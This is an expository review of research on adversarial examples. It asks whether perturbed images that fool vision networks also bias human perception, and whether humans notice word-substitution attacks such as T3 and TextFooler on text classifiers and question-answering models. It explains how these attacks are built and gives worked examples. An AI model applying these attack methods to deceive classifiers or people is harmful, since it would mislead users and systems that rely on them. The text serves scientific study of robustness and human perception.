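A barely visible perturbation can bias what people see, but only slightly, and so far only in experiments that give people no better basis for choosing. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Although the omelette still looked like an omelette, people chose the version that neural networks also scored as more cat-like about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

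Noticing a perturbation and being biased by it can each happen without the other. To measure bias, researchers need to know which way the perturbation should push people's answers, and then count how often the answers move that way.

### Cats perturbed towards "dog"

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools several networks to fool another one too. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, and for the main task they kept only images that fooled all ten. They also put a "retinal layer" in front of each network to blur the picture increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the centre. This stops the attack from relying on fine detail that a viewer couldn't make out. The attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that weren't among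 the ten.

The 38 participants sorted briefly flashed pictures into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The researchers removed pictures whose overall colour revealed the category, such as those with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs. Some of the remaining pictures had no perturbation, some had one that pushed the networks towards the other category, and some had that same perturbation turned upside down.

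The upside-down version is the important control because it has the same strength, colours and texture, but its details no longer line up with the picture. It changed the answers of the two outside networks at most 1.5% of the time. If people made mistakes only because the pictures were noisy, they should have made about as many with either version.

People made more errors with the aligned perturbation than with the upside-down one. Veerabadran and colleagues put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They present this as Experiment 1 of their paper, but the data come from Elsayed's group, so it isn't a replication. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the 91 sets of answers came from only 38 people, many of whom worked on more than one pair of categories, and the analysis seems to treat the sets as independent. In 61 of the 91 sets, the person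 was less accurate with the aligned perturbation.

### Hidden detail as a rival explanation

The upside-down control accounts for general loss of quality, but not for the possibility that the aligned perturbation hides the details people need to recognize the object. Suppose an attack on a cat picture makes its strongest changes to the ears and muzzle, in the upper half. Flipping the perturbation would move those changes to the carpet and leave the face clear. People would then make more mistakes with the aligned version even if nothing in it resembled a dog, and every mistake would count as "dog" because the only choices are "cat" and "dog".

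Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to classify the cat and dog pictures. They still got 13.5% wrong with the aligned perturbation, compared with 8.9% with the control. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may have come from the perturbation covering detail in the pictures. It is unclear how much, because hidden cat features and added dog features could both cause mistakes that extra time doesn't fix.

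The result also weakens the conclusion Elsayed and colleagues drew in 2018 that their images fool people in a hurry but not people with unlimited time. They mostly left readers to confirm this by looking at the pictures. They also ran an email survey of 13 people, but it covered only one image, a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake.

The aeroplane task from the same experiment is better evidence of bias, because hiding detail in the image would not favour either of the two wrong answers. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the attacker's target significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones. Elsayed's group suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation had made them confident. The slower people may instead have realised that neither answer was right and guessed.

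These perturbations were all more than barely visible, though, and the researchers raised the budget from 32 in the main task to 40 for the aeroplanes. The experiment shows that a visible perturbation can bias what people see at first glance.

### Paired pictures and unlimited time

Zhou and Firestone, Yuan and colleagues, and Dujmović and colleagues had also studied how people respond to conspicuous adversarial images. Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes that people might dismiss as noise, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and no time limit. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, so that people couldn't choose between them just by naming the object.

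They ran three experiments of this kind, each with different people. The examples in the table use cats, but the experiments also covered other targets, including dogs, birds and bottles. The last column shows the average over the four budgets.

| Experiment | What the photograph shows | The two versions | Question | People | Shift from 50%, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | One perturbed to be more cat-like to networks, one to be less | Which looks more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 |
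| 3 | Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other blocks: more like a truck? | 389 | 5 to 7 |

In Experiment 2, the perturbation might merely sharpen the cat in one image and blur it in the other, making the sharper one look more like a cat. Experiment 3 uses a mirrored perturbation as its control. This is stricter than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. But the mirrored and unmirrored perturbations may not be equally visible, even though they are equally strong. In a follow-up test, images with the unmirrored perturbation did look more distorted, although people reportedly weren't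 choosing on the basis of distortion.

The cat-or-truck experiment is the most convincing of the three because it uses the same pair of pictures for both questions. Suppose the truck version happens to look cleaner, and people therefore pick it 60% of the time whichever question they are asked. They would then agree with the networks on 60% of truck questions and 40% of cat questions, which averages 50%. Any other general preference, such as for sharper or brighter pictures, cancels out in the same way. The average was above 50%, which can happen only if people's preferences change with the question.

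Participants could still have been guessing deliberately. At a budget of 16 the changes can be visible, and someone might reason that furry speckles suggest a cat and straight lines a truck. The researchers may have encouraged this, since they told participants to use their own judgement but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's. They found no evidence that more conspicuous changes swayed people more, but they measured conspicuousness with a computed similarity score, which may not match what people see.

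Guesswork of this kind seems much less plausible at a budget of 2, where the effect was smaller but still statistically significant in all three experiments. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people gave the answer the networks predicted 52% of the time.

A two-point effect is detectable only in a very large sample. Apart from a few attention checks, each person judged 96 pairs, or 24 at each budget if the researchers divided them evenly. Someone guessing on 24 pairs will typically score about 10 points above or below 50%, so no single participant's answers could reveal a two-point bias. All 389 people together gave about 9,300 answers at each budget, and chance typically moves an average of that many answers by only about half a point. The bias was measured in the group's average, so we can't tell whether everyone shares it.

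The networks were also better at predicting the direction of the effect than its size. The researchers took a network that was not used to make the images and compared how strongly each pair affected the network and people. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. They may be low partly because few people judged each pair at each perturbation strength, which makes the human scores noisy.

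### What forced choice does to a weak signal

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), an account for general readers on Google DeepMind's website, reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The bias was measurable because they had to choose anyway. An average score of 52% could mean that people had a useful hint on 4% of the pairs and guessed at random on the other 96%, since 4 plus half of 96 is 52. It could also mean that they leaned very slightly towards the predicted answer every time.

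*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives participants a "Cannot tell" button when they name the content of a degraded image, because lucky guesses would otherwise be counted as recognition. In a study of slight bias, such a button would probably hide the effect, as the "both look clean" option may have done with Dutta and Zhang's patches.

Forced choice also makes the result easy to overstate. People can pick one omelette as "more like a cat" than another even if it looks nothing like a cat. The perturbation biased a choice that was otherwise close to chance, but when Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed images, participants made relatively few mistakes even at a budget of 16.

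Choosing the predicted picture 56% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, and 52% to about 0.07. Zhao's participants, who were looking for noise at a budget of 8, had a d′ of 0.88. The attacks and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people seem to detect such noise much more reliably than it sways their choices.

Machines are far more susceptible than people. At a budget of 2, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network that the attackers had no access to gave it 85.3% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of this gap to inattentive participants, whose answers drift towards 50%, and most of it to real differences between human vision and the networks.

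Elsayed's group and Veerabadran's group both warn that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy, but no participant in these experiments judged trustworthiness. Veerabadran and colleagues add that a weak effect on individuals can be reliable across a population. That is true of their averages, but they measured the effect with pairs of pictures that were otherwise nearly identical. A voter who looks at a politician's face has many stronger reasons to trust or distrust it, so a two-point bias measured this way would probably have much less effect.

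### The experiments did not test watermarks

Veerabadran and colleagues took their pictures from existing image collections, using ImageNet for the brief-viewing experiment and Microsoft COCO and OpenImages for the paired ones. None of the pictures was AI-generated, although The Decoder covered the research under the headline *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images*. The article presented it as a finding about watermarks, the hidden marks that let software recognise a picture as AI-generated. Neither the 2023 paper nor the account by Elsayed and Mozer mentions watermarks.

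The confusion seems to arise because watermarks and adversarial perturbations can both consist of small pixel changes. But a watermark has to carry a signal that a detector can read, while the perturbations in these experiments pushed networks towards a particular category such as "cat". Without that push, the paired experiments would have had no predicted answer to compare people's choices with. They therefore give no reason to think that a watermark would make people think of cats. The Decoder itself concedes near the end that SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermarking system, may work differently from the perturbations in the study.

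### Which networks produce the bias, and the role of shape

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal layer was important, partly because a perturbed cat image looked less like a dog when they left the layer out. Veerabadran and colleagues also used a retinal layer in the paired experiments, but could not detect a reliably strong gain from it.

The researchers then compared two kinds of network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture and build up from local patterns, roughly as the early stages of human vision do. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. Both kinds were trained on the same data and reached about 86% accuracy on ImageNet. In a repeat of the cat-or-truck design, people gave the predicted answer 51.5% of the time with perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from the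 self-attention networks. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

A direct comparison gave a much clearer result. In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards the same category by a different kind of network, with a budget of 16. When asked which looked more like that category, they favoured the self-attention network's version by 10 to 13 points.

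The researchers think shape explains this result, because people recognise objects largely by shape, whereas many networks rely heavily on texture. In tests with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the self-attention network relied on shape somewhat more than the other network, scoring 46.9% against 41.7%. Its perturbations also contained more edges, which often followed the outlines in the photograph. The more the two perturbations differed in edges, the more people tended to favour the one with more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16.

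Shape may well be part of the answer, but this experiment is less convincing than the cat-or-truck design. Both versions aimed at the same category, so no opposite question cancelled out a general preference for one version. People might have picked the self-attention version because its changes had more visible structure, whichever animal the question named. The researchers ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but not in visible structure. In the repeat of the cat-or-truck design, which does cancel such preferences, the advantage was one point at most.

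How the perturbations are made may matter as much as the type of network. For the paired experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks at once and made perturbations that kept working when the image was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shrunk to half its size or shifted sideways. Elsayed's group had noticed that perturbations that work on many networks or from many viewpoints sometimes contain features that people recognise. A one-step attack on a single network might influence people less, or not at all.

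### Stronger effects from robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got far larger effects by changing the network used to create the perturbations. They perturbed photographs using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or versions of it trained on adversarial examples. Their 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine categories, including the correct one.

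Perturbations from the ordinary network did not move people towards the target. With the best robust network and the largest perturbations allowed in the main comparison, people named the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. When the perturbations were designed only to push people away from the right answer, about 90% of the answers changed. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

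The null result for the ordinary network is compatible with Veerabadran's paired experiments, because people who can name the object in front of them do so, which hides a bias of a few points. Gaziv and colleagues also attacked one network at a time, which may have made the perturbations less effective on people.

Their large effects, however, came from substantial changes to the images. They limited the total size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, rather than the change to each pixel value. The limit was 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, this would change every colour value by about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, but the attack could also concentrate its changes in a few places. A limit of 2 steps per value, the smallest in the paired experiments, comes to about 3 on the same measure.

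A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of that size doesn't change people's answers. But a perturbation of that size made with a robust network can add recognisable parts of a dog to a picture of a frog. If most people then answer "dog", they may just be describing what the picture now shows. Elsayed and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by keeping their perturbations too weak to change what a person with unlimited time would call the object. Smaller budgets are more relevant to a bias that people might not notice. With the best robust network, the share of people naming the target passed 10% at a budget of about 9, which is about 6 steps per value if spread evenly.

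No independent group appears to have repeated the paired experiments between 2024 and 2026. Everyone who wrote the 2018 paper also co-wrote the 2023 one, so the evidence that very small perturbations bias perception still comes from one team. The participants' answers are public, however.

Researchers have extended this work by using robust networks instead. *L-WISE* (2024) reverses the attack by perturbing pictures towards their correct category, which makes them easier for people to recognise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies differences between people by adjusting networks to individual participants and using them to steer each participant's answers to ambiguous images.

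Robust networks don't necessarily see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust networks classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study agreed with people on 49% to 51% of the pictures made to target it, which is about chance.

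That figure is less damning than it sounds. The two networks always disagreed about a picture, so whenever one matched a person's answer the other did not, and the four scores had to average about 50%. None of the four did clearly better than the others, which is the informative result. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

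## Do people see in adversarial images what machines see?

People can often see the colour or pattern behind a network's wrong label, but they rarely see the object the label names. When they have to choose between the network's label and an unrelated one, they pick the network's well over half the time, but this agreement almost disappears when the other labels fit the picture about as well.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations, but most of the changes discussed here are easy to see, and some of the pictures never showed a real object.

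### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of them, participants were told that a machine sometimes labels pictures in surprising ways, and guessed which label it had given each one. Some of the pictures were fooling images, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies images at random and keeps the ones that a network labels most confidently. One is a golden blob that the network labels "bagel", and others look like television static. The rest were perturbed digits from Papernot and colleagues, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill".

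Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants chose the machine's label more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often participants chose that label on average.

| Pictures | Options | Score from guessing | Average agreement with the machine | Participants above the guessing rate |
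|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | The machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| The same 48 | The machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| 8 images like television static | Which image matches a given label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| 100 perturbed digits | The nine digits other than the original | 11% | 16% | 89% |
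| 22 photographs with a noise patch | The machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 106 objects with a misleading texture | The machine's label or a random one | 50% | 60% | 83% |

Average agreement of 16% is consistent with 89% of participants beating the guessing rate of 11%, because a weak tendency to agree with the machine puts most people above that rate if each of them judges many pictures. If every participant had a 16% chance of matching the machine on each of the 100 digits, about 89% of them would finish above the guessing rate, which is the share that Zhou and Firestone found.

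People who couldn't see the images would still score about 45% on this measure, so that is the fair comparison for Zhou and Firestone's 88% and 90%. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that if blindfolded participants chose among 48 labels for 48 images, about 26% would match the machine at least twice and 37% would match it exactly once, which is the number of matches expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone counted half of the people with exactly one match, which brings the blindfolded group's total to 45%.

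Ten per cent is still nearly five times the guessing rate. When participants guessed the machine's answer from all 48 labels, its label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. But it was the most popular choice for only a quarter of the images, and much of the agreement comes from a few pictures, such as one that the network labels "chain-link fence" and that looks like a chain-link fence.

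The digit result is also compatible with Papernot and colleagues' earlier finding that people mostly still read the original digit. Zhou and Firestone removed that digit from the choices and asked people which of the others the machine had reported. Someone can read a 4 as a 4 and still find it slightly more like a 7 than a 2.

### When the other labels also fit

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, 200 people chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. Half of them saw the network's label and three random ones. The other half saw the network's label and three wrong ones that shared something visible with the image. For example, a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano" came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5%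 of the time when they resembled the image, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is a natural rate of agreement, because the researchers chose the competing labels by eye to make the task hard. But the network had those labels too, among 1,000 that included lighters, missiles and table lamps. It still classified the image as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence, whereas an orange curve only helps people narrow the options.

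Zhou and Firestone tried to address this problem by offering the machine's second-ranked label as the alternative, and agreement stayed at 62%. But when a network assigns 99% confidence to its top label, the second-ranked label has almost none and may not be one that people find tempting.

They also suggest that a network's confidence may exaggerate a small lead for its top answer. Its last step, the softmax function, converts scores into probabilities and can turn a modest difference in score into a large difference in probability. If researchers counted people's choices as votes and applied softmax to them, the result might look just as confident. This may be fair for the static-like images, because people's most popular answer matched the machine's for six of the eight. It explains much less about the competing labels, where people's choices showed hardly any lead.

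Agreement also depends on which image represents a category. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each category, so Dujmović's group first asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. New participants agreed with the network far more often than chance when shown the most similar images but less often than chance when shown the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both sets. If the network had learned anything close to the human idea of a penguin, every image it confidently labelled "penguin" should have looked at least a little like one to people.

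How the images are made also matters. On close inspection, the static-like images in Zhou and Firestone's study often have a small object-like patch near the centre. Dujmović's group made their own static-like images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a network was more than 99% confident. They showed people three of these images and asked which one contained a given object. People did no better than guessing, and no single image had agreement significantly above chance.

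In the last experiment, each of 20 images fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the other labels were random, but slightly below chance when the other labels were competing. The selection of images weakens this result because the first author removed any image that looked like a real example of its category. This makes sense in a study of adversarial images, but it also discards the pictures on which people and networks agree most.

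Zhou and Firestone are right that many conspicuous adversarial images contain something visible that fits the machine's label, and that people can use it to reject labels that don't fit. Their broader claim, that human and machine classification of these images are "robustly related", holds only for favourable labels and images. As they point out, a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog, but a network that must pick a label cannot express that distinction. They also doubted that anyone would find a gibbon in the famous panda picture, and they left out images of that kind.

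### Pictures optimised to change people's answers

Instead of hoping that a picture made for a network will also work on people, researchers can aim at people directly, provided they have a good enough stand-in for human vision. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, built one from a monkey. They recorded 22 neurons in a face-selective part of a macaque's brain while it looked at about 1,000 pictures, and fitted a network to predict the responses. They then altered a photograph of a human face step by step to reduce

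$$\lVert M(x) - P \rVert^2$$

where M(x) is the predicted response to the altered picture x, and P is the average response that they had recorded for monkey faces. A second term discouraged fine-grained noise.

They compared this with several other methods, including simply blending the original x with a similar picture from the target category:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_{\text{target}}$$

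λ is the share of the target picture in the blend. People on Mechanical Turk saw each picture for a second or more and chose between two categories. The table gives the results for the largest change tested. The controls changed the picture by the same amount without targeting a category, for instance by blurring it or adding the targeted change upside down.

| Change | Most successful method | Answers for the target category | Most successful control |
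|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | Model fitted to monkey neurons | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | Blending, after aligning the two faces | 77% | 31% |
| Random noise to human face | Blending | 94% | 18% |

All three directions passed 50%, but the model of monkey neurons did best in only one. The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because at that size of change the blend was roughly two-thirds a photograph of a face, so it was reasonable to call it a face. People were also asked whether each picture showed a face, which probably encouraged them to look for one.

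The human-to-monkey result is more interesting because blending did significantly worse with the same amount of change, even though the largest change allowed a blend that was about half monkey face. Each percentage rests on only 20 altered pictures, with four or five raters for each. People took the images made with the neuron model for monkey faces 64% of the time, but when Yuan's group classified the same kind of images from recorded monkey neuron activity, only 19% came out as monkey faces. The small sample may not explain this gap.

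Adversarial images made for a set of 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on people, even at the largest change. Yuan and colleagues estimate that switching a person's answer between human and monkey faces took a mean squared change more than 100 times larger than switching the networks' answers. Because that measure squares each pixel's change, the typical pixel had to change about 11 to 19 times as much for people as for the networks.

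Gaziv and colleagues did better with adversarially trained networks that they had not fitted to a brain. People named the attacker's target 60% of the time, whereas blending in a picture of the target at the same budget had no effect on their answers. This is consistent with Yuan's results, because Gaziv's budget of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. A blend within that budget contained less than a quarter of the target picture, while Yuan's blends contained half or more.

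The method worked with different kinds of starting picture. People named the target 55% of the time when the starting picture was a photograph from the internet or social media, and 70% of the time when it was random noise, although the altered noise often looked unconvincing for some targets. Pictures altered towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird, often contained recognisable features of both.

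Training networks to withstand larger perturbations didn't always make them better guides to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues compared networks trained against perturbations of size 1, 3 and 10, measured on the same scale as their limit of 30. Perturbations made with the network trained at 3 changed people's answers most efficiently. Even these typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network of the same kind.

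### Why robust networks still categorise differently

A change that pushes both people and a network towards "dog" shows that they rely on some of the same features. They could still disagree about many other pictures. Reznik and colleagues tested this with their 1,008 pictures that split pairs of robust networks. For each picture, they gave two networks different target labels, A and B, and searched the image generator's output for one that made this sum small:

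$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x)$$

Here p₁ is the probability that the first network assigns to its target label, A, for picture x, and p₂ is the probability that the second assigns to its target label, B. The sum comes close to zero only if both probabilities are close to 1. Using a generator instead of adjusting pixels freely kept the pictures looking like objects.

Each of the four networks in these contests matched people's answers only about half the time, but people weren't guessing. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the picture's other nine viewers at least 85% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled identically, the networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

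The four scores had to average about 50%, but one network could still have scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network, that network scored 86% to 88%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%.

The 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, less than the 81.3% agreement between participants. Pairs of these networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people (67.3%). The networks therefore seem to differ from people partly in ways specific to each network, so these pictures don't reveal a single way of seeing that machines share and people lack.

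Robust training leaves room for this because it makes a very limited demand. In its standard form, it looks for parameters θ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that most increases the network's loss on a training photograph x without changing any colour value by more than four steps on the 0–255 scale. The outer part adjusts the network to keep the average loss low under these perturbations. Training therefore aims to make the network give the same label to every version of a photograph within that limit.

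Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 85 steps per colour value, going by the distance that Gaziv and colleagues report. These zones therefore leave a large gap between a photograph of a lion and one of a race car, and the training does not determine where in that gap "lion" should end. Two networks can meet the training requirement equally well with different boundaries, and neither boundary has to match the one people use.

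Greater robustness may not bring networks closer to human perception either. Among the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between agreement with people and accuracy under attack, accuracy on ordinary photographs, or network size. This is weak evidence because all 17 ranked near the top of the same robustness leaderboard, and with so few networks, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant.

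The comparison with people is also somewhat lopsided. The researchers searched for pictures that made the networks disagree, but they had no way to search for pictures that make people disagree, and people may have blind spots of their own. The 14-point gap applies to the unusual pictures they found and would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### When the label stays and the object disappears

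The usual adversarial attack changes a network's answer but not people's. Researchers have also made images in which people can no longer recognize the object, although the network's answer stays the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied images that produce the same activity in one layer of a network as a given photograph, so the later layers respond to both in the same way.

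According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people could still make some sense of pictures matched at an early layer, but pictures matched at a deep layer looked like noise. People sorting these into 16 categories did little better than guessing. Adversarial training helped more than the other methods the group tried, but it did not eliminate the difference between people and models.

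In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Ali Borji reverses the usual attack more literally. Instead of setting a largest allowed change, the method sets a smallest one and requires the label to stay the same:

$$D(x, x') > \varepsilon_{\min} \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

D is the distance between the original picture x and the altered picture x′, and f(x′) is the network's label for x′, which must remain the correct label, y. Each step increases the network's confidence in y. If x′ gets too close to x, the method moves it back to the minimum distance.

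Borji tested only five people, who gave 260 usable answers about photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. For comparison, they also saw photographs with the same amount of random noise. The sizes of change in the table use the same kind of measure as Gaziv's limit of 30, but these photographs have far fewer pixels, so a size of 16 means a change of about 74 steps per colour value.

| Size of change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
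|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct, altered pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People correct, altered pictures | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

The drop from 85% to 8% is probably too steep to be due to chance, even though the 8% for altered pictures is only one correct answer out of 12. People mostly chose "Cannot tell" at that size, so they were failing to recognize the object rather than mistaking it for another.

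However, random noise lowered people's accuracy about as much. The pilot therefore gives no evidence that the altered pictures hide objects from people in any special way. Enough noise of either kind makes a tiny photograph unreadable. Borji's claim that the gap isn't simply due to lost detail rests on results from a second network, not from the participants. That network was right about 49% of the time on the most heavily altered pictures and 15% of the time on pictures with random noise.

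The second network scored 49%, so much of what kept the first network at 100% was specific to the first network. On larger ImageNet photographs, which Borji did not show to people, a second network labeled about one in eight correctly when the changes were moderate, and almost none when the changes were larger.

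## Do readers notice substituted words, and does the text still make sense?

Readers often notice when an attack has swapped words in a short review, and they find the altered version harder to understand. In the largest study, participants said a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. Some attacks preserve the reviewer's opinion but make the writing look odd. Others raise slightly less suspicion, but readers can no longer reliably tell whether the reviewer was pleased.

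Researchers who tested only their own attack had reported better results for the attacker, partly because they asked different questions.

### Early claims that readers are hardly affected

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) added a sentence to the text without changing the original words. The method turns a sentence into a list of numbers, adjusts the numbers until the model under attack gives the answer the attacker wants, and turns the result back into words. According to one passage, Jonathan Powell of the BBC had suspended a television series in 1989. After the attack added "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", a question-answering model answered that Trump had ended the series.

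The study used 533 crowd workers, and the researchers concluded that the altered texts barely affect people's judgement and are much less noticeable to people than to machines. But they didn't ask any of the workers whether they noticed changes. Twenty-eight workers compared texts from two versions of the attack and chose the better-written one, which can't show how either compares with an unaltered text. The other 505 judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions about passages.

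Their answers don't really support "barely". Accuracy on sentiment fell from 95% to 82%, so the error rate more than tripled. With about 100 texts of each kind, a 13-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

The question-answering task is a rare test of usefulness, because people had to find facts in the altered passage. Their score, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, fell from 91 to 82 or 83 out of 100, depending on the version of the attack. Most of the wrong answers were not the ones the attacker intended, so the false sentence seems to have distracted people more than it deceived them. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to breaking ties at random when workers disagreed. Breaking every tie in favour of the answer closest to the correct one raised one score from 83 to 89. They don't report the same correction for the original passages, whose score might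 also have risen.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large database of word meanings. At each step, the attack picks the synonym that brings the text closest to the point where the target model changes its answer. It fooled two models with at least 96% of film reviews while replacing about 3% of the words. On news items, it succeeded about 87% of the time but replaced 15% to 16% of the words.

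Five crowd workers judged each of 100 altered texts and 100 originals from each collection. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Question | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, altered | News, original | News, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 92% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Similarity to the original | 4.13 | 3.40 | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Likelihood that a machine replaced words | 2.59 | 3.14 | 2.18 | 3.16 |

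The last row shows that workers gave altered texts higher ratings for machine editing than the originals in both collections, by about half a point for reviews and a full point for news. These ratings don't support the researchers' conclusion that their altered texts are "hard for humans to recognize".

For the similarity scores in the "original" columns, workers compared a text with an identical copy of itself, a useful control that most studies lack. They gave identical film reviews only 4.13, so the score of 3.40 for altered reviews reflects a smaller drop than it first appears. The scores for altered news items can't be explained this way, because workers gave identical copies of the news items almost full marks.

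Length may explain why the news items fared worse, because replaced words are easier to spot when they make up more of the text. The reviews average 258 words and the news items 43, so the attack replaced about eight words in a typical review and about seven in a typical news item.

### TextFooler under closer examination

Morris and colleagues tested two existing attacks. One was TextFooler, the attack from the soup example. The other was GeneticAttack, which creates many altered versions of a text, combines the most damaging ones and repeats the process. For each combination of attack and review collection, they picked 100 texts that had fooled the victim model and got ten answers about each from crowd workers.

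When workers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler scored 3.28 out of 5 and GeneticAttack scored 2.70. Both scores are below the researchers' pass mark of 4, and 3.28 is close to "not sure". The workers also disagreed a good deal, with only about five of the ten giving the most common answer on average.

TextFooler's word substitutions can change a text's meaning or make it read oddly. In one film review, it changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "ride" to "motorbike". In another, it turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". It also changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the model's classification changed from negative to positive. A reader might well agree with the new classification. An attack counts as successful whenever the model's answer changes, even if the new answer is a fair reading of the altered text.

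The attacks also introduced grammatical mistakes that people rarely make. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, on 3,115 altered texts and their originals. It found 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates", compared with 20 in the originals, and 123 cases like "to knew", compared with 2.

Morris's judges sorted sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews into real and altered with 69.2% accuracy. The paper's appendix shows that they were cautious about calling sentences altered. They labelled 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals "computer-altered", which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.07. When they chose that label, they were right three times out of four.

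Morris's group then tried to build a version of TextFooler that people would accept. They asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and used the ratings to set how similar a replacement had to be. On a scale where identical words score 1, TextFooler accepts replacements that score at least 0.5, while the new version requires 0.9. The new version also sets a stricter similarity limit for whole sentences and rejects any change that makes LanguageTool report a new error.

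| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Accuracy at telling altered from original | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| Attempts that fooled the model | 86.6% | 10.6% |

An accuracy of 58.8% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4 for an unbiased observer, so people could still tell some of the sentences apart. But the attack now failed nine times out of ten. The researchers removed the new limits one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the limit on word similarity brought the success rate back up to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. Much of TextFooler's success had therefore come from replacements that people don't accept as synonyms.

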